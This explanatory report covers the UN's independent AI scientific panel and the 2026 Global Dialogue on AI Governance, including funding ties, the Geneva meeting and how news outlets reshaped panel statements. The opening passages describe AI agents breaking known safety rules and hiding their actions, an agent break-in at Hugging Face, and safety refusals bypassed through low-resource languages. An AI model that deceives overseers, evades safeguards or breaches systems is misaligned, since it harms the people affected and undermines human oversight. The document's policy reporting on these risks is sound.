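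The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises two explanations from the brief. The ordinary one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that agents may come out of training with goals that nobody intended, break safety rules they know about and hide what they did. Better security would deal with the first, while the second might require companies to change how they train their models. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that agents will remain controllable.

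The second brief, on how countries can build their own AI capacity, came out in November, just before the Bridgetown summit. In it, the panel says countries do not need to develop frontier models and can instead use existing systems, adapt open-weight ones or build small systems for particular tasks, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). A country can adapt a language model at modest cost with an open model, rented computers and carefully chosen local data. The panel found that the data has the most lasting value, because people can reuse it with each new model, but attracts the least investment.

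The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary on the website of the UN's innovation network (UNIN), says that many models perform much worse in underrepresented languages, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may therefore answer it in another language. The panel recommends test sets that native speakers help to develop. For example, Tigrinya-speaking nurses could write questions that their patients ask, have the model answer them, and mark every answer that would hurt somebody. A translated American test would miss many of these mistakes, especially if it were machine-translated.

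A small health ministry could follow this advice next year. But the panel goes too far when it adds, in Xinhua's summary, that countries can "sidestep many AI risks" this way. An attacker can still use a frontier model against the power grid of a country whose government never buys one. The panel had written in July that poorer countries are especially exposed to attacks and misuse, and that developers can do almost nothing to stop people misusing open-weight models, the kind it now suggests adapting.

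### Who pays, and who has ties to whom

The Preliminary Report names the panel's donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which was funded from the fortune of eBay's founder. It does not give amounts or conditions. It contains no declarations of interest from members, so the public cannot see what they disclosed to the UN. Tucker and colleagues call this a failure to demonstrate independence but "not evidence of capture". They disclosed their own interests, including Virginia Dignum's seat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

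Publishing the declarations would also help in fairly innocent cases. The Omidyar Network invested in Rappler, the news site that Ressa co-founded, and gave up its stake in 2018. That is no reason to distrust her, but it would look better if she disclosed it herself than if a newspaper reported it.

On 25 September, four days after the brief on OpenAI's agents, a British news outlet published an investigation by Ahmed (2026), *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*. It reports that the panel has close ties to people and groups who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

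A panel member can be tied to an AI company through a third party, such as a donor who supports both the company and the member's institute. Bengio has publicly documented ties of this kind through his non-profit, LawZero. Its first donors included Jaan Tallinn, an investor who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

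Such money does not by itself show influence on the panel's findings, and the findings give little sign of any. The September brief was very unflattering to OpenAI. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy have funded research on AI catastrophes for years, so any influence their money had was probably towards more alarm about the companies' products. Some critics would answer that alarm helps the biggest companies, because strict rules are hardest on small competitors. That is possible, but by the same reasoning any criticism of a company would count as helping it.

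The UN's acknowledgement doesn't settle the matter either, because most people who know enough about AI to sit on the panel have taken money from somebody with a stake in it. It matters more whether members with a conflict stay out of the relevant discussions, and in July Tucker and colleagues were still asking for rules on that.

Bengio's professional interests may matter more than his donors. LawZero develops AI to monitor agents, and the September brief, which he promoted as co-chair, concludes that existing safeguards are failing. He may be right, and many researchers without such a project agree, but he has a reason to want this conclusion. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examines his roles in Britain. The British government gave notice in 2025 that it would award £720,000 without competition to Mila, the institute Bengio founded in Montreal, citing his position as chair of the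 International AI Safety Report. He also joined the advisory board of a research programme that funds a project he leads. Kahl objects that nobody has shown that anyone reviews these roles together, though he does not claim that any single one broke a rule.

The opposite worry is that company employees on the panel understate the risks. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms. They include Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce, whose chief executive co-chairs the ITU's new commission. In the negotiations, nearly all governments wanted to protect the panel from the industry, though they disagreed about much else. States can also influence the panel. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital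 Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

The published text shows little sign of leniency toward AI companies. The panel writes that safety now depends largely on the goodwill of developers, a criticism companies would be unlikely to want in the report. But a company employee's influence would be greatest over what the panel left out, and outsiders can't check that without drafts or minutes. The four company employees among the panel's 40 members could not outvote the rest, though one of them might easily be the only person in a working group who knows how a frontier model is trained.

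Tucker and colleagues describe how other scientific bodies handle experts' declarations of interests. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues favour the European Medicines Agency's approach for the AI panel and think Member States and the UN would have to introduce it. Individual members could publish their own declarations without waiting for them to act.

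## What happened at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance

Five days after the Scientific Panel published its Preliminary Report, its co-chairs presented the findings to governments at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, at the convention centre that also hosted the AI for Good summit that week.

Annalena Baerbock, the President of the General Assembly, had appointed two ambassadors to chair the meeting, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. The ITU and UNESCO coordinated the secretariat that supported them. The General Assembly had prescribed seven topics, which the co-chairs compressed into four themes:

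- the opportunities and wider effects of AI
- the divides between countries in access and skills
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights, including transparency and human oversight

People and organisations sent 1,532 written submissions before the Dialogue. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (skills, infrastructure and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. Participants were divided in the same way during the two days in Geneva.

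### Two days of short speeches

The timetable comes from eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a page by a UN-led partnership on online trade:

| Session | Length | Main speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Opening ceremony | 1 h 10 min | Senior UN officials |
| Scientific Panel's report | 1 h | Panel members |
| Government statements | 3 h 30 min over both days | Ministers and other heads of delegation |
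| Stakeholder statements | 1 h | Companies, civil society, universities |
| Opportunities; divides (in parallel) | 2 h each | A panel, then registered speakers |
| Safety; human rights (in parallel) | 3 h each | A panel, then registered speakers |
| Existing governance initiatives | 1 h 30 min | A panel |
| "Dialogue of Dialogues" | 1 h 30 min | Chairs of the four themes, governments, stakeholders |

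Governments therefore had three and a half times as much plenary time for their statements as everyone else, but it still wasn't enough. Each country had three minutes at the Dialogue's launch in New York in September 2025, according to the UN's concept note, *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025). At that rate, about 70 of the 163 countries that sent delegations to Geneva could have spoken.

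The thematic sessions were more mixed, with a government and a stakeholder co-chairing each one, but they left little room for conversation. Jovan Kurbalija of the Diplo Foundation, who co-chaired the session on divides, counted 43 speakers and 12,084 words. That is about 280 words each, or roughly two minutes, which left speakers little time to respond to one another after stating their own positions. The sessions on safety and human rights also ran at the same time, so a country with one delegate had to choose between them.

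The "Dialogue of Dialogues" was meant to bring the discussions together. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a machine-made transcript of the second afternoon, shows how little time there was for this. López gave each thematic chair two minutes to sum up a discussion of two or three hours. Nine people then spoke from the floor: five for governments, one for the UN's housing agency and three for other organisations. Chile's science minister, who had already given a national statement that afternoon, ran out of time just after calling for a move from intention to action.

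Delegates could put a national position on the record, or email it to the secretariat for the website if the list of speakers was too long. They could also make offers, as Thailand's digital minister did when he proposed his country as a "sandbox" for trying out AI rules under supervision. An online Partnerships Hub displayed more than 350 commitments and projects. There was no text to amend, so nobody could propose an amendment or call a vote.

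In April, López spoke of producing tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. When an AFP reporter asked on the first day what concrete results to expect, she named the co-chairs' summary and the Partnerships Hub.

### Who came, and the figure of 111

The co-chairs' summary puts attendance at over 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and more than 1,000 stakeholder organisations, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The figure of more than 4,200 that Tammsaar gave in his closing speech was the number of people registered.

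Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before. This can't be literally true, because UNESCO's members had all adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and Rwanda's technology minister told the Dialogue that 49 African countries had adopted a declaration on AI in Kigali the year before.

The figure of 111 probably goes back to the 2024 finding that 118 countries took part in none of seven AI initiatives outside the UN. In the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a transcript of the co-chairs' session with reporters, Tammsaar recalls Guterres telling him that more than 100 countries were not involved in AI affairs. He then says that "107 of the 170" countries were represented in Geneva, which seems to mean that 107 of the countries present were among those Guterres had described. The 111 would then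 be a later count of the same group. If so, only seven of the 118 were absent, and most of the roughly 30 absent countries already took part in at least one of the other initiatives.

That would be a good result for the UN, but a narrower one than Guterres claimed. People have dropped the original finding's qualifications as they repeated it. The researchers wrote in the South China Morning Post that they had looked at "a sample" of efforts outside the UN. By June 2026, Morocco's UN ambassador was saying that the 118 took part in no major international AI governance initiative, according to iAfrica's *Morocco’s UN envoy calls for inclusive global AI governance ahead of Geneva*.

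The United States was the most important absentee. It had also been alone in opposing the project at the 2025 launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, although Microsoft and Meta took part in that event.

### What speakers said about capability and risk

Guterres opened with three warnings, which he attributed to the Scientific Panel, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power over it, and AI-generated lies. In his speech, published by the United Nations as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he said that institutions built for machines that follow commands are not ready for "machines that decide". This was the closest he came to discussing loss of control, a term he didn't use. He also called the panel's experts independent of any company, though four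 of them work for American technology firms.

He then set out four priorities. He wanted common safety standards and tests for frontier models, and red lines that keep people in charge of serious decisions in courts, hospitals and policing. He asked for money and training for poorer countries, including a Global Fund for AI. He also wanted AI companies to publish how much carbon their systems emit and how much water and land they use.

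His most specific proposal was an AI Child Safety Pledge. Before releasing a system that children can reach, a company would have to test it for dangers to children, under independent oversight. The company would also have to stop its AI from making sexual images of children, and detect, report and remove any that appeared. If a child showed signs of distress, the system would have to stop and connect the child to a person. Outsiders could check whether a company was complying, which they could not do for most proposals made in Geneva.

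Baerbock argued that countries can act without waiting for all 193 UN members to agree. She told reporters that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had allowed users to undress women and girls in photographs, and that the feature was disabled soon after India objected. India has this influence because few companies want to lose such a large market. The Maldives, which has about half a million people, lacks that influence, and its minister asked the countries at the frontier of AI to build the technology "as a bridge, not as a wall".

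Of the first nine speakers in the government session on 7 July, five spent most of their time on development topics such as infrastructure, skills and economic uses. Only Germany and the EU said much about the most advanced systems. Germany announced an institute to evaluate them, and the EU's representative said frontier AI had reached capabilities that were unimaginable even a few weeks earlier. He also warned that criminals could use AI to damage power grids.

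Indonesia's minister summed up her country's view as "capacity before compliance". Senegal's minister said West Africa still needed connections, devices and electricity before it could benefit from AI. A government with those problems has understandable reasons to use its short speaking time on them and leave the topic of runaway agents to others. Austria's state secretary, by contrast, called for a binding global framework, saying that rules, not good intentions, stop harm.

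The organisers gave safety its own session, which took up three of the ten hours of thematic discussion. Paula Bogantes Zamora, the Costa Rican minister who co-chaired it, reported that fixed rules will not be enough for systems that act on their own over many steps. She wanted shared testing methods, a way for countries to report incidents to one another, and laws that make clear whether the developer, the company using an agent or the person operating it is responsible for what the agent does. This was good advice, and the break-in at Hugging Face later that month would have been an obvious case to apply it to.

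### The co-chairs' summary

The summary describes four "areas of emerging convergence". UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives their wording, which amounts to this:

- AI holds great promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks and countries build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still decide who benefits, so investment and cooperation are essential.
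- Everyone must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers "a distinctive convening platform" for doing it together.

Probably no government would object to the first three. The fourth is more revealing because one of its reasons for cooperation is "to identify areas of possible convergence", which means that part of what countries agree on is the need to look for points of agreement.

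The list has no separate area for safety. The full title of the third theme was "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI: interoperability and compatibility of approaches". The list includes the second half, in a phrase about "interoperable approaches", but omits the first. It doesn't mention testing, incident reports, red lines or loss of control, and it includes no duties for companies. The co-chairs may have left these out to be accurate, since Indonesia and Austria had not converged on rules.

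The co-chairs wrote the text in the weeks after the delegates went home, and governments did not negotiate it. A government that dislikes a sentence can therefore say that it is the co-chairs' opinion, and the United Nations describes the text in much the same way. In a negotiation, Austria would have proposed a sentence about binding rules, Indonesia might have asked to delete it, and diplomats would have spent days looking for words both could accept. The result might have been just as bland, but each government would have had to defend it afterwards. The United Nations adds that avoiding negotiation lets every country take part on an equal footing. This argument has some merit, since a small mission can send someone to give a speech more easily than it can staff weeks of drafting.

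The delay also left outsiders unsure of the result. At the end of July, civil society groups were still asking the co-chairs to include particular points. By then, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (Zhang, 2026) had reported that the Dialogue "called for" a global governance system, although the Dialogue had adopted no text.

López told reporters that the summary, together with the Scientific Panel's report, would be the basis for "common understandings" that governments would decide on in 2027. If she is right, diplomats may start negotiations from these four paragraphs, and people who want rules for frontier models will have to add those rules.

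### The ITU's "Ten Pillars"

The ITU had held its own AI Governance Dialogue a year earlier, on 10 July 2025, during the AI for Good summit. Its co-chairs were Majed Al Mesmar, who heads the United Arab Emirates' telecommunications regulator, and Anne Bouverot, France's envoy for AI. Like López and Tammsaar, they issued a summary in their own names, the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025), which the ITU published as "Ten Pillars for AI Governance".

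ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says that the pillars "could provide a valuable input" for the UN's Dialogue. It is hard to find evidence that they did. The United Nations traces the Dialogue to the Secretary-General's advisory body and the Global Digital Compact, and mentions the ITU for its standards and its summit. The four areas of convergence don't refer to the pillars either.

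At the close of the 2025 meeting, the ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, spoke of a "huge hunger" for skills, infrastructure and a say in decisions, and all three were prominent in Geneva a year later. But developing countries had been asking for them for years and didn't need the ITU to suggest them. The agency probably had more influence in 2026 through its staff in the secretariat than through the pillars.

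### What participants objected to

Urvashi Aneja, founder of Digital Futures Lab, a research group in Goa, India, spoke at the Dialogue and later criticised it in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026). She and Gupta praise the co-chairs for consulting widely. More than half of the written submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group. But they object that the Dialogue treated access to AI as good in itself, and so avoided asking whether AI works in development projects and who profits from it.

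Ministers from the Maldives, Senegal and Indonesia asked for the emphasis on access themselves, so the UN did not impose it. Their citizens may see things differently, and a minister who has just launched a national AI strategy is unlikely to question publicly whether it was worth the money.

Aneja and Gupta also complain that speakers discussed harms without saying who caused them, and largely left out AI in warfare and domestic surveillance. The General Assembly had excluded military uses, so the co-chairs can't be blamed for the omission of warfare. Surveillance was within their remit, but a meeting where governments do most of the talking is a poor place to bring it up. Aneja and Gupta argue that many of these harms are already well documented, so the problem is a lack of enforcement. They want the Dialogue to set expectations on disclosure and red lines that regulators could use.

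The Global Network Initiative (GNI), a coalition of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors, held a meeting the day after the Dialogue. Its *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026) records that several civil society groups had found no opportunity to take part, and that participants described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". Participants also asked how the organisers chose speakers and what happened to the submissions. Those discussing safety wanted developers to be required to build systems that people can control, an idea that would have fitted easily into the co-chairs' summary.

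Other complaints were practical. Linda Bonyo, a Kenyan lawyer who reported on the human rights session, named two people who had missed the meeting because they could not get visas. She said the average African participant had spent €2,500 to get to Geneva, while some others had paid only €200. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions ask for help with visas, confirmation for everyone on the list of speakers, and two weeks' notice of changes to panels. These changes would cost little and might do more for participation than adding more text about inclusion.

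### Is attendance a result?

The co-chairs accepted some of this. At the GNI meeting, López acknowledged that indigenous peoples, women's groups and environmental groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers. Tammsaar pointed to donors' funding for travel, and said the Dialogue's main achievement was to create a UN platform where countries could talk about AI at all. The EU had made a similar argument in its statement, EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), calling the Dialogue the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on AI governance.

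The meeting's main result was that people came to it, which had some value. A country can't bargain over AI until it has officials who know the subject and a position to defend, and a ministry preparing a speech for Geneva has to develop at least some expertise and a rough position. Small countries also got some attention. In her closing speech, López quoted the Maldivian minister's statement that his country was not there "to be a footnote".

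This defence has two weak points. About 30 countries did not come, including the one where most companies that build frontier models are based. The ITU also said that developing countries would have "full standing to shape outcomes", but governments could shape the meeting's outcome only by persuading the co-chairs. Attendance is a reasonable result for a first meeting, but it will be a much weaker defence after a second.

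### New York in May 2027

That second meeting is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* names the new co-chairs as Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, whom the President of the General Assembly appointed on 16 October. The Scientific Panel will supply its next annual report. The discussions will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027, where governments can negotiate a text.

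Tammsaar asked countries to bring "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments" to the New York meeting. Guterres, who proposed the child safety pledge and the Global Fund, will have left office by then. Baerbock expected the fund to exist before the meeting but could not say how much money it would have. Delegates will also need visas from the United States, whose government has so far preferred to avoid the meeting.

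## How journalists report what is said at UN meetings on AI

Delegates in Geneva could read the Scientific Panel's Preliminary Report and question its co-chairs. Almost everyone else who heard of the report learned about it from a news story, and often saw only the headline. In 2023 reporters had presented one robot's answer as the opinion of a whole group, and scientists' remarks can change in similar ways when they are reported. Two events in 2026 were recorded well enough to trace such changes: the press conference that launched the report on 1 July, and an event in New York on 21 September where three panel members talked about how people should discuss the dangers of AI.

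### The launch on 1 July

The phrase from the launch that spread furthest, "catastrophic harm", came from the press release, in which the UN (2026) quoted Yoshua Bengio. He said there was growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI, and that "science currently cannot guarantee" that more capable systems "will not cause catastrophic harm", either on their own or through malicious users. According to the UN's automatic transcript, nobody used the phrase at the press conference.

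In his spoken remarks, Bengio said there were "no known technical guarantees" that AI will follow instructions, norms or laws. He added that the gap between what AI can do and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", a phrase from the report.

Some stories were published before he spoke at the launch, which was due to begin at 11:00 in New York. The technology site Engadget published *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026) at 8:03. The Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune posted a Reuters story, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), at 10:26.

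Reuters followed the press release closely. Its story opened by saying that AI was outpacing science and policy, "meaning there are no guarantees the technology will not cause catastrophic harm". But it attributed this to the panel, while the press release had attributed it to Bengio. The headline replaced the double negative "cannot guarantee it will not" with "may".

Saying that something can't be ruled out is logically close to warning of it, but people understand the two differently. No airline can guarantee that none of its planes will ever crash, but a headline that the airline "warns of a crash" would alarm passengers. People expect a warning to mean that somebody has seen signs of a particular danger.

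Both Bengio and the panel had used the word "may", so the headline writer did not invent the stronger version. The word "unchecked" also preserves part of their condition, that the danger comes from capabilities growing faster than people's ability to manage them.

The coverage left out more of the uncertainty. When a South African reporter asked about urgency, Bengio said companies could "hit a wall" as soon as the next month, though he knew of no evidence that AI had reached a plateau. He said progress could also continue at its current pace, or speed up as AI does more of the work of designing its successors. Some people in the companies thought this might be 18 months to two years away. Bengio said he was agnostic about which would happen.

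None of this could appear in a story written before the press conference. The Jerusalem Post still published the same Reuters text, with nothing from the co-chairs' briefing, at 12:23 New York time, about twenty minutes after the event ended. The headline on the page is accurate: "UN panel warns AI is outpacing scientific understanding, government policy". But browser tabs and shared links show a different one, *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, which is wrong because nobody had said anything about harm to science. Somebody had probably combined "scientific understanding" and "catastrophic harm" to fit them on one line.

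A reporter from the news agency IPS asked a question at the press conference, and the agency's story is noticeably different. *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) includes both the plateau and the exponential scenario and does not mention catastrophe. Bengio had said that science of the highest integrity should inform policy, but IPS mistakenly reported that he wanted the policies themselves to meet that standard.

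### How a capability became vaguer

The same stories also changed the panel's finding about capability. The panel had cited METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. Reuters wrote that AI's "task complexity is doubling", which replaces length with complexity and omits that the tasks were in software. A long task isn't necessarily complex, and rapid progress in programming doesn't show that AI is improving at the same rate in nursing or law.

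UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) kept the reference to programmers but made the timing sound more certain. It reported that agents "will soon" complete tasks that take people days or weeks, whereas Reuters had written "potentially". It also said reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous systems "are lacking", while the panel had called them underdeveloped. In the press release, Maria Ressa said the risks "are too high", which UN News reported as "already" too high. Each change is small, but all three make the situation sound more urgent.

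The German financial news agency dpa-AFX then began its story, *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* (2026), with almost the same sentence as UN News. The headline presented "too high" as the study's finding, although in the press release the words were Ressa's personal comment.

### The UN's own part

Four days after the launch, UN News put the phrase about harm in a headline. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) reprints that story, which UN News presented as interviews with Bengio, Ressa and the two co-chairs of the Global Dialogue. Bengio's remark about catastrophic harm matches the press release word for word. One of Ressa's answers, which begins "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand", also matches the press release, but the press release attributes the words to António Guterres.

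At least part of this "interview" therefore seems to come from prepared statements, and UN News attributed one of them to the wrong person. It would be unfair to blame newspapers alone for the wording of their headlines when the UN's press office wrote the most quotable sentence and its news service picked out its two most alarming words.

### Other choices

Several outlets did not mention catastrophe in their headlines. The German digital rights site netzpolitik.org used a line that Guterres had spoken at the launch: *„Wir können nicht mehr sagen, wir hätten von nichts gewusst“* ("We can no longer say we knew nothing") (Baack, 2026).

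Euronews' *Window to control AI is narrowing as UN warns of growing inequality* (2026) focused more on the gap between rich and poor countries. The narrowing window in its headline has some basis in the report, which says conclusive evidence may come too late to act on. But Ressa had told reporters, "The window to act is open." Euronews published the story in 13 languages, and the web address of the Turkish version translates roughly as "the chance to control AI has been missed".

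China's state news agency ran very different headlines in English and Chinese. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) is neutral. 新华网's *联合国报告呼吁尽快完善人工智能治理* (2026) means that a UN report calls for better AI governance as soon as possible. The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, and at the press conference Bengio and Ressa turned down repeated requests for recommendations. It was Guterres who told governments not to wait. But the Chinese article does include the panel's sentence about the gap between capabilities and risk management, with the condition that most of the English versions shortened or left out.

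### The event of 21 September

During the opening week of the General Assembly, an AFP reporter asked panel members about recent statements on the dangers of AI, and about Jacob Coxon in particular. Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said in early September that AI developers believed their work "could kill us all" this decade. An engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July had said it might already be too late for humanity to avoid this.

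The fullest version of AFP's story is in a Ugandan newspaper, as New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). It quotes three members of the panel:

- Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, answered AFP's question. She said that scientists should invest in understanding what they know and what they don't, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful".
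- Ressa said that people had long treated AI risk either as existential, with killer robots on their way, or as something that "doesn't really matter". She thought the truth was more nuanced and that nobody should turn it into an ideology.
- Bengio separated what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree. He said the trouble with "shouting very loudly" is that other people can do it too. He wanted a rational worldwide discussion that covered both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

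All three criticised the way people talk about the danger. In the words AFP printed, none of them said that the danger was small or that Coxon was wrong. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could give Barral's answer, but so could someone who is worried about it and wants better experiments. She works for a company that builds frontier models, so she has a reason to prefer a calmer debate, and AFP was right to mention her job. One of the two groups Ressa criticised was the people who dismiss the risk. Bengio's objection to shouting was practical, since people tend to answer a loud claim with an equally loud denial and the public learns nothing.

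AFP's headline fairly represents what Coxon and others said, but it puts "apocalyptic" in quotation marks even though the word does not appear in any of the quotes in the story. The word may be AFP's own description of their remarks.

The story also leaves out the brief the panel published that day on the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. In its press release, the United Nations summed up the panel's concern as "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Two days later Bengio told the Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat". Neither statement contradicts what he said on the 21st, because a person can call a threat severe without shouting. But someone who read only AFP's story might think the panel had spent the day trying to reassure people.

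### From criticism to refutation

In India, the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) continued "UN AI Panel Warns Against 'Apocalyptic' AI Rhetoric", which attributed the views of three speakers to a panel of 40. The line under the headline adds to the confusion. It is a sentence from the middle of AFP's text about the engineer who "made similar comments" and thought humanity's eradication might be unavoidable. AFP was comparing his comments to Coxon's, but directly under the headline they seem to be similar to the panel's.

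Huanqiu, the website of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, went further. The headline of 陈 (2026), *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥*, translates as "AI 'doomsday theory' refuted by UN experts". Refuting a claim means showing that it is wrong, which none of the three speakers had tried to do. The first paragraph is much milder and says only that such talk is "not advisable".

The story includes Bengio's distinction between knowledge and extrapolation and his remark that experts disagree, but leaves out his call to discuss how severe the risks are. Instead, it quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had told the American broadcaster CBS three days before the event that the chance of the world ending in 2030 was 0% and that spreading fear was irresponsible. The quotation is relevant, and the story properly attributes it to CBS. But Huang was denying the risk, and he sells the chips on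 which most AI runs. Quoting him after the panel members makes his denial look like a plainer statement of what they meant.

The following seven stories come from a web search on the two events. They are included because their headlines or cuts differ, so they illustrate what can happen to a remark but not how often it happens. Three are news agency stories in local newspapers.

| Outlet | Headline | Kept | Dropped or added |
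|---|---|---|---|
| **1 July** | | | |
| UN News | "'The science is here': UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment" | Bengio's "cannot guarantee" sentence | Dropped the plateau scenario; added "already" to Ressa's "too high" |
| The Express Tribune, with Reuters' text | "Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns" | Bengio's sentence | Has nothing from the press conference |
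| Xinhua, in English | "UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance" | Bengio's sentence | Cut Ressa's mention of risks "to our species" |
| IPS | "UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference" | Both of Bengio's scenarios | Dropped the possibility of catastrophe |
| **21 September** | | | |
| New Vision, with AFP's text | "UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks" | Remarks by all three speakers | Does not mention the panel's brief of the same day |
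| Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, with AFP's text | The same | Bengio's call to discuss severity | Cut his remark about shouting |
| 陈, in Huanqiu | "UN experts refute AI 'doomsday theory'" (translated) | Bengio's point that experts disagree | Dropped his call to discuss severity; added Huang |

### Why the wording changes

Most newspapers cannot afford a correspondent at the UN, so they buy agency stories and put their own headlines on them. This spreads the news cheaply, but it can make one account look like several. Someone who saw the Reuters story in both Pakistan and Israel would have read the same reporter's interpretation of the same press release twice. Pakistan Today's *UN panel warns AI could pose catastrophic risks* (2026) carries the byline "News Desk" and uses the same picture as *The Express Tribune*, so even a careful reader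 would struggle to tell how independent the article is.

Editors also shorten agency stories to fit, and qualifications are easy to cut because the story still makes sense without them. UN News, Reuters, Xinhua and IPS all covered the launch, but none mentioned Ressa's remark that the members had written the report in about a month and a half, or that its figures ran only until May. Both facts would have helped readers decide how much weight to give the report.

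The person who writes a story often doesn't write its headline. A second person can catch an exaggeration, but may know the subject less well and has about ten words to get readers to click. Engadget's page data list the reporter as the one who proposed the story and a colleague as "headline approver", and the headline in this case was restrained.

Reporters' questions also affect what becomes news. Ten journalists put questions to the co-chairs on 1 July, and only AFP's brought up "the end of humanity". She compared AI with climate change and asked whether the panel should at least be able to say where a dangerous path might lead. Bengio didn't take up the phrase. He replied that truth gets distorted when people mix it with preferences, which was why the panel left policy to others. In September, AFP asked about people who predict that AI will kill everyone, and this time the answers became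 the news. Both times, a reporter raised the subject. It was fair to ask, since former employees of the leading companies were saying such things in public. But "UN experts warn against apocalyptic rhetoric" sounds like a planned announcement, and at least Barral's part of it was a reply to a question.

In these headlines, "UN" can mean the Secretary-General, an agency, the panel of 40 independent scientists, or one of those scientists answering a question. The headline of Massoud (2026), *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, a story for the Abu Dhabi newspaper *The National*, attributes the warning to the UN itself, although the UN neither reviews nor approves what the panel writes. A Google DeepMind executive's remark about fear would probably have received much less attention if the headline had identified her by her employer.

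The same habit can make the UN seem to contradict itself. On 7 September the French radio station Europe 1, working with AFP, published *L'IA avancée pourrait poser un «risque existentiel pour l'humanité», alerte l'ONU* (2026), in which "the UN" warns that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. Two weeks later, UN experts warned against apocalyptic rhetoric. A reader who saw both headlines might reasonably conclude that the UN had changed its position, although different people had spoken about different things.

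### What larger studies have found

In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied a much bigger sample of AI news, 760 articles that six British outlets published over eight months. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

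Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues (2019) analysed 399 articles on AI published in five large American newspapers between 2009 and 2018. Journalists wrote about the benefits of AI more often than the risks, but described the risks more specifically. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz (2017) studied 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times* and found more optimism than pessimism throughout, though worries about losing control of AI had grown towards the end of that period.

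ChatGPT seems to have changed news coverage of AI. Igor Ryazanov and colleagues (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied 5,846 articles published on popular English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They found that coverage increased tenfold, centred more on experts and political leaders, and linked AI more closely with danger. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins (2023) sorted 671 British headlines from the first months of 2023 by theme and found that impending danger was the most common.

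These studies cover general news in English, so their findings may not apply to coverage of UN meetings. But reporters at UN meetings can hear experts and political leaders talk about the dangers of AI, and such talk became more common in the news after ChatGPT's release.

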